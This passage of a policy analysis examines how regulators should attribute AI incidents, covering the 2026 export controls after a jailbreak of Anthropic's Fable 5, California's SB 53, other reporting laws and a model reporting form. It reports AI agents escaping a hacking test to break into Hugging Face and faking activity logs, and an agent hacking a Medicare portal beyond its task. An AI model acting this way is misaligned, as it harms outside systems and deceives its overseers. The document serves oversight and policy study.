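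It is unclear how much the government had checked before it acted. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the role of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, and said the law did not require one. His answers do not establish that CAISI assessed Amazon's finding before 12 June.

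The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw it. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. A record of the calls would probably resolve the disagreement.

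| Claim | Who made it | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| A simple prompt got round some of Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon | Anthropic confirmed it, and Moussouris read the paper |
| Other models could do the same things | Anthropic | Outsiders could test similar prompts, but not the original ones |
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Commerce Department | Nothing specific, because the department published no evidence |
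| Anthropic refused to fix the flaw | Sacks | Only conflicting accounts from each side |
| New filters stop the technique | Anthropic | CAISI tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic |

#### Why the government restored access

On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

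By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also reported that CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, repeats this finding but appears to take it from Anthropic's announcement, so it is not a second source. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong too, its view also casts some doubt on the need for the order.

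Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. When he announced the withdrawal, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

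The government may have lifted the order because the new filter fixed a real danger, because officials concluded that the danger was smaller than they had feared, or because they got the commitments they wanted. Lutnick's statements are consistent with all three explanations, so a regulator should not cite the restoration as proof that the order worked or that it was a mistake.

The filter only weakly supports the first explanation, because a determined user may find another technique. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic conceded that the new filter more often flagged harmless requests during routine coding.

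#### How the order compares with the decision rule

Anyone with Amazon's paper and access to the models could have checked most of its claim within days. The paper might have been dangerous to publish, but CAISI could have read it in confidence and run the same prompts on Fable 5 and its rivals. Judging how serious the jailbreak was would have been harder. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed scale for this, and has since proposed one based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

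The government should have weighed the first of these most heavily, because it determines how much harm a restriction can prevent. Suppose four in five attackers who lost access to Fable 5 would have done as much harm with another model. A restriction that would otherwise have prevented 50 units of harm would then prevent only 10. If it cost 10 units, it would break even only if the danger were certain, and this restriction probably cost much more than a typical containment rule. The NSA itself lost access to Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

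On 12 June, officials did not know how well other models would do. If the jailbreak had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5 to the public, attackers could have found flaws and kept using them after Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. That possibility could have justified pausing public access to Fable 5 for a week or two while CAISI ran the comparison.

The actual order was much broader and applied "until further notice". Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's finding of risk a factual basis, but considered a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented. If officials were mainly worried about who had Mythos, they could have begun with a list of approved organisations, which is roughly what they adopted two weeks later.

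In this case, the regulator also withheld evidence. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to remedy the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the restrictions. The department does not appear to have published a reply. If it had answered these questions in its original letter, Anthropic would have known what to fix and courts would have had something to review. According to Spencer Fane, the letter that ended the controls still sets no criteria for reimposing them and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

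The episode may also have affected companies' candour. Amazon's report to Anthropic was the kind of disclosure that makes models safer, but it contributed to a shutdown that hurt Amazon's own investment. Other companies may now hesitate to report flaws in a partner's model, or be too eager to report flaws in a competitor's. A commentary in Semafor argued that Anthropic had praised its own safety testing so heavily that the jailbreak surprised the government. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find jailbreaks, but the warning was easy to miss in an otherwise reassuring announcement.

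### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence regulators should need in general. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. It proposes four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to conditions.

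*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need to meet it. Developers publish selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and a technology can work well for years before a disaster. The paper also compares calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

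Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason not to postpone process regulation, which can require developers to provide the missing information.

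They list 15 aims for process regulation, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, in February 2025, before California passed SB 53, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government AI institute. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. They cite legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, and argue that developers will avoid documenting dangers unless the law requires it.

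The containment example supports part of this argument. Finding out whether the model was at fault was worth about 6, so a reporting duty that settled the question at a cost of less than 6 would be worthwhile even if it prevented no harm directly. A permanent ban needs much better evidence because it costs more and is harder to undo. Bommasani et al.'s high standard of evidence therefore makes sense for a ban, and Casper et al.'s lower standard makes sense for a reporting duty.

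Casper and colleagues are less convincing on the burden of process rules. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks from AI, which may be true of registering a model. But an independent assessment can delay a release, and inspectors can leak secrets. A process rule can also act as a substantive one in practice. The June order formally required Anthropic only to apply for a licence, but everyone lost access to two models as a result.

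Casper and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that their 15 aims would burden developers, and they reply that leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. The second is that the resulting information will lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. That is a good answer if policymakers read the evidence fairly, but a company that expects them to misread it has some reason to worry.

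The dispute also involves a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to AI or technology companies that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but they do not refute the case for a high standard, which people without such ties also make.

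Neither side opposes using evidence, and both want more research on the risks. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting, most of which resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list. According to Casper and colleagues, Bommasani's group did not specify what regulators should do to bring these about. In practice, the two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether governments should compel developers to produce the evidence now or wait to understand the risks better.

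## Reporting duties, penalties and protection for staff who speak

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, already compels developers to produce some evidence. It requires companies that train the largest models to report certain incidents to the state and forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under the law's definitions, whether a developer has to report an incident can depend on what the developer says caused it.

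### How SB 53 defines risks and incidents

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to that harm by doing one of three things:

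- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Help with weapons is mainly a misuse risk, and evading control is mainly a misalignment risk. Cyberattacks can be either, but the statute covers only those without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads this as excluding any attack that a person directs, however large. On that reading, if an AI agent caused $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the damage would count if the agent attacked on its own initiative but not if a criminal told it to. A developer could therefore escape a duty by blaming a malicious customer rather than its model.

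The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would have been hard to fit into this definition even if it had caused enormous damage, because human operators approved the important steps.

SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). For legal purposes, this settles part of the dispute about baselines in uplift studies, because a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions but not to a rival's chatbot.

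The duty to report applies to a narrower category, the "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

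Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. Amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Operational failures have no category of their own. For example, Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters would not have been a critical safety incident. However, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework.

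The category for deception excludes anything that happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model disables its monitoring in a test built to see whether it would, the developer need not report it. This is sensible, because having to report every such result would give developers a reason to run fewer of these tests. But the exclusion does not cover tests of other behaviour or apply to the other three categories.

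### The Hugging Face attack under these definitions

OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, wrote in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The statute's exclusion is narrower, covering only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed this test to elicit hacking, so any deception of OpenAI could still have been reportable.

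Whether OpenAI had to report the attack therefore depends on how one explains it:

| Explanation of the attack | Relevant part of SB 53 | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the test environment let the agents out | None | No |
| The agents exceeded their instructions, and OpenAI lost control of them | Loss of control | No, because nobody died or was injured |
| The agents also deceived OpenAI to get round its monitoring | Deception | Yes, if this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |

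On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports METR's finding, published on 26 August, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

Faked logs look like an attempt to deceive whoever reads them. Snow may still have been right if the agents were hiding their activity from the test's scorer, or if the deception didn't increase the risk of catastrophe enough. But an official can't decide either question from the developer's first account of a network flaw. The emergency services office later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but its statement did not address the logs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened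 an investigation into the attack.

In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Such conduct is a better trigger for a report than the existing one, because an official can apply the test without first deciding why the model acted. It would miss a model that deceived only its own developer, so California would also need to keep the deception category.

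### What a misleading statement costs

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A smaller developer that makes such a statement about catastrophic risk still breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

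A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not protected. Anthropic's July 2026 explanation of its break-ins, which it later withdrew, is a useful test. Nothing published suggests bad faith, but relying on the models' own statements may not have been reasonable. A court might never have to decide that, because it could find that a statement about the cause of three break-ins was not a statement about catastrophic risk.

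The fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The maximum fine for one violation equals about 16 minutes of that revenue. If the attorney general had a 10% chance of discovering a false statement and winning the case, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Reputational damage would probably deter the company more.

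The chance that a violation is discovered may well be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

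The reports also contain little about causes. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to give the cause or the other explanations it considered. If it learns more afterwards, it "may" file an amended report but does not have to. A developer in Anthropic's position could therefore leave an explanation on file with the state after it had stopped believing it.

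The secrecy provisions are better designed. The state exempts incident reports from public records requests, so developers have one less excuse for leaving things out. When a developer redacts a document it must publish, it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it.

### Other reporting rules

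The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to serious harm "directly or indirectly", so a developer cannot avoid reporting merely by showing that something else contributed. Fines for these developers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

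The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other serious harms. Signatories also have to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and update the report until the incident is resolved. These requirements are much more useful for attribution than the short description California requires. It is less clear that they would apply to an unreleased model being tested in the United States.

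New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When the governor signed it, her office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under that description, a developer could take a month to decide whether an incident had occurred and still claim to have reported on time.

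Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could help with attribution if auditors sample the incidents that a developer decided not to report. If the developer misclassifies an incident and so does not report it, the state has no report to question, and an auditor who reads only filed reports will not find the mistake.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalty for a misleading account. A regulator can treat a company's broken promises under the accord as evidence about its reliability, but can do little else.

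### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed a reporting law for frontier developers by the start of December 2026. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the House referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

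As introduced, the bill would require critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. It lists four kinds of incident, three of which do not require any harm. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and license the independent organisations that check developers' work. One official could then compare a developer's explanation with the findings of an organisation that had checked its work.

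Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill, has since been reworking it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. The original would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

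The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes another bill, by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would give developers seven days to report incidents, including a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown. Developers would file an initial report and supplement it as they learned more, roughly as Anthropic did voluntarily and in public between July and September.

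Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In the meantime, a new House caucus on AI safety plans to assess the causes of incidents for Congress, partly through members' industry contacts. Unless the caucus has outside investigators, it may hear mostly the developers' explanations.

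### The Medicare breach and the deadline problem

An incident in Australia shows why a reporting deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

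OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. So OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

A 15-day deadline running from discovery would have expired by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. OpenAI would have missed both. But neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and its discovery, and a developer that looks for breaches less often would have longer before it had to report. A 15-day deadline running from the breach would have expired on 4 July, when OpenAI may not have known that there was anything to report.

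A better rule would require developers to search the records of any agent that could reach outside systems, and to do so within, say, 30 days of each run. It would also require them to report within 72 hours of the first credible sign that a model had entered someone else's system without permission, whether or not they knew why. If OpenAI had found the breach on the last day of the search period, its report would have been due on 22 July, 50 days before it sent the email.

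The main objection is that automated searches produce many false alarms. The first scan in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, far more than any regulator could use. The 72 hours should therefore start when a reviewer concludes that the access probably happened, with a limit on how long a flagged transcript can wait for review. Waiting for the developer to settle on a cause can take months.

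A law should also specify who receives the report. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, and OpenAI was not responsible for most of that nine-day delay.

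The email's emphasis may have added to the delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. This was accurate, but it drew attention to the portal's weakness. Services Australia treated the breach as a low-impact cybersecurity problem, and a briefing for the minister stated that it had no regulatory implications. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its security chief replied that it had concentrated on the "cyber incident perspective". Among the last to hear about the breach were the specialists most likely to ask why an agent researching medical spending had broken into a server.

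At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He called the breaches accidental. That fairly describes OpenAI's intent, but the agent found another way to get the data after one way failed. Its transcript would show whether it recognised that it lacked permission.

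Governments may also want to keep such incidents quiet. Before one became public, the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement. A victim can have good reasons for a short delay, such as fixing the flaw first, but a reporting law should not let the victim and the developer agree not to tell the regulator.

### What a share prospectus can add

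The filings that securities law requires give a regulator another version of the developer's account. A company that sells shares to the US public is liable for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, and investors generally do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's lawyers will therefore have checked its 2026 prospectus more carefully than an ordinary blog post.

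CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. These include malicious users who might develop weapons or launch cyberattacks, and "misaligned behavior" such as a model gaining access to other organisations' systems. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. Anthropic presented those incidents to investors as a risk from the models themselves, which is modest confirmation that it meant its September revision.

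Most of the risk section is much weaker evidence. Listing a danger helps protect a company from lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to include every danger they can think of, whether or not the company considers it likely. The likelihood ratio of a general warning is therefore close to 1. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX's risk section is 38 pages long. Anthropic's is longer, which could mean that Anthropic sees more danger or only that its lawyers were more thorough.

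Specific statements are more useful. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's prospectus warns that safeguards such as filters may be "inadvertently disabled". At Anthropic, the filters had already been off for contractors for almost a year. US courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe something that has already happened as only a possibility, as in shareholder cases against Alphabet and Facebook. A regulator should check whether the prospectus also discloses that the filters were off.

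The prospectus also repeats Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. Liability for false statements makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the account, but the passage adds no evidence from outside the company. Investors can sue over a false statement only if it was material to them, and the exact share of the hacking that Claude did may not have been material.

Investors also want different information than regulators do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that the filing played down the danger and treated alignment problems as fairly ordinary. He also read it as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Yet Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for anyone else. A regulator could compare the dated statements in a prospectus with such decisions and ask when the company's plans changed.

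### Staff who contradict the official account

Employees can sometimes supply evidence that no company document contains. They may know of a warning that managers ignored, a test whose results were never reported, or an earlier draft that gave a different cause. Their evidence is particularly important for the Hugging Face attack, because the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded to it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

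SB 53 protects covered employees, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Other employees are protected if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update their directors on those reports every quarter.

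These protections have large gaps. The Institute for Law & AI notes that they exclude contractors and outside evaluators, so they would probably not cover an employee of Irregular who knew that someone had noticed unexpected network traffic during Anthropic's tests. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures.

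An employee who thinks her company has attributed an incident to the wrong cause also has to judge, before she speaks, whether SB 53 protects her. She is clearly protected if the company's explanation is a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because that would break the law. If the incident was too small to count as a catastrophic risk, the explanation may be wrong without being illegal, and she may have no protection. A simpler rule would protect any worker, including a contractor, who gives a regulator evidence that an incident report is false or incomplete.

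Protection also makes silence more informative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 39% chance that a developer has wrongly denied that its model was at fault, and that 30 engineers would know if it had. If each had a 1% chance of speaking up, silence would lower the estimate only to 32%. If better protection raised that chance to 5%, silence would lower it to 12%. The calculation assumes that the engineers decide independently, which colleagues rarely do, so the real effect would be smaller.

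Much of what staff have said in public in 2026 concerns the pace of AI, not the cause of any incident. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said. But his resignation does not show whether misalignment caused a particular break-in. In the summer, 1,134 people in the industry signed a letter asking the US government for a way to slow the AI race. They share workplaces, friends and reading, so a regulator should not count their signatures as 1,134 independent findings.

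Testimony about particular events is more useful. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that work there had included studying what would happen when models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. If so, OpenAI may have documents from that time showing that it foresaw this kind of failure, and an investigator could request them. Herbert-Voss now runs a company that sells automated hacking services. That interest should be noted, but it is no reason to ignore a claim that documents could confirm.

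An employee who reports a concern may see only part of the company, misremember a meeting or resent a manager. Regulators should ask each employee what they saw themselves, what they heard from others and which records would confirm their account. They should put the same questions to staff who support the company's account, since they may fear for their jobs or hold valuable shares.

### A model reporting form

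A reporting form should let developers report promptly without guessing at the cause, so the form below separates what happened from why. Developers may answer "not yet known" about causes, but they must give a date by which they will update that answer. The last column uses the Medicare breach as an example.

| Part of the form | What the developer states | Example: the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
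| Facts | Times, model version, instructions, actions, systems and data reached, and which safeguards were running | The agent's task was to research medical spending. On 19 June it ran instructions on a government server and read non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models. |
| Competing causes | Any human intent to cause harm, the model's behaviour, each operational failure, and any mixture of these | Nobody is known to have wanted a break-in. The agent went beyond its task. The portal had a security flaw. |
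| Evidence for and against each cause | Logs, transcripts and reruns, who holds them, and which statements rest only on the model's own words | OpenAI holds the transcript, and Services Australia holds the server logs. OpenAI states whether it has rerun the task with an explicit ban on entering private systems. |
| Searches made | Period, models and number of runs covered, search method, and an estimate of what it would miss | OpenAI lists the runs in its retrospective review and the share that a person read. |
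| Material withheld | What is missing, the reason, and who can inspect it in confidence | Details of the flaw stay private until the portal is safe. Officials can read the full transcript. |
| Correction | The date of the next update, the person responsible, and the result that would change the explanation | OpenAI reports the results of its reruns within 30 days. |

The penalties should match this structure. A developer should be fined heavily for concealing a fact or misdescribing a search, because it can report both accurately from the first day. It should not be fined for an honest explanation of the cause that later turns out to be wrong, as long as it stated its evidence and filed the correction on time. If the correction is late, the fine should grow with each day of delay, so that even a large company cannot ignore it.
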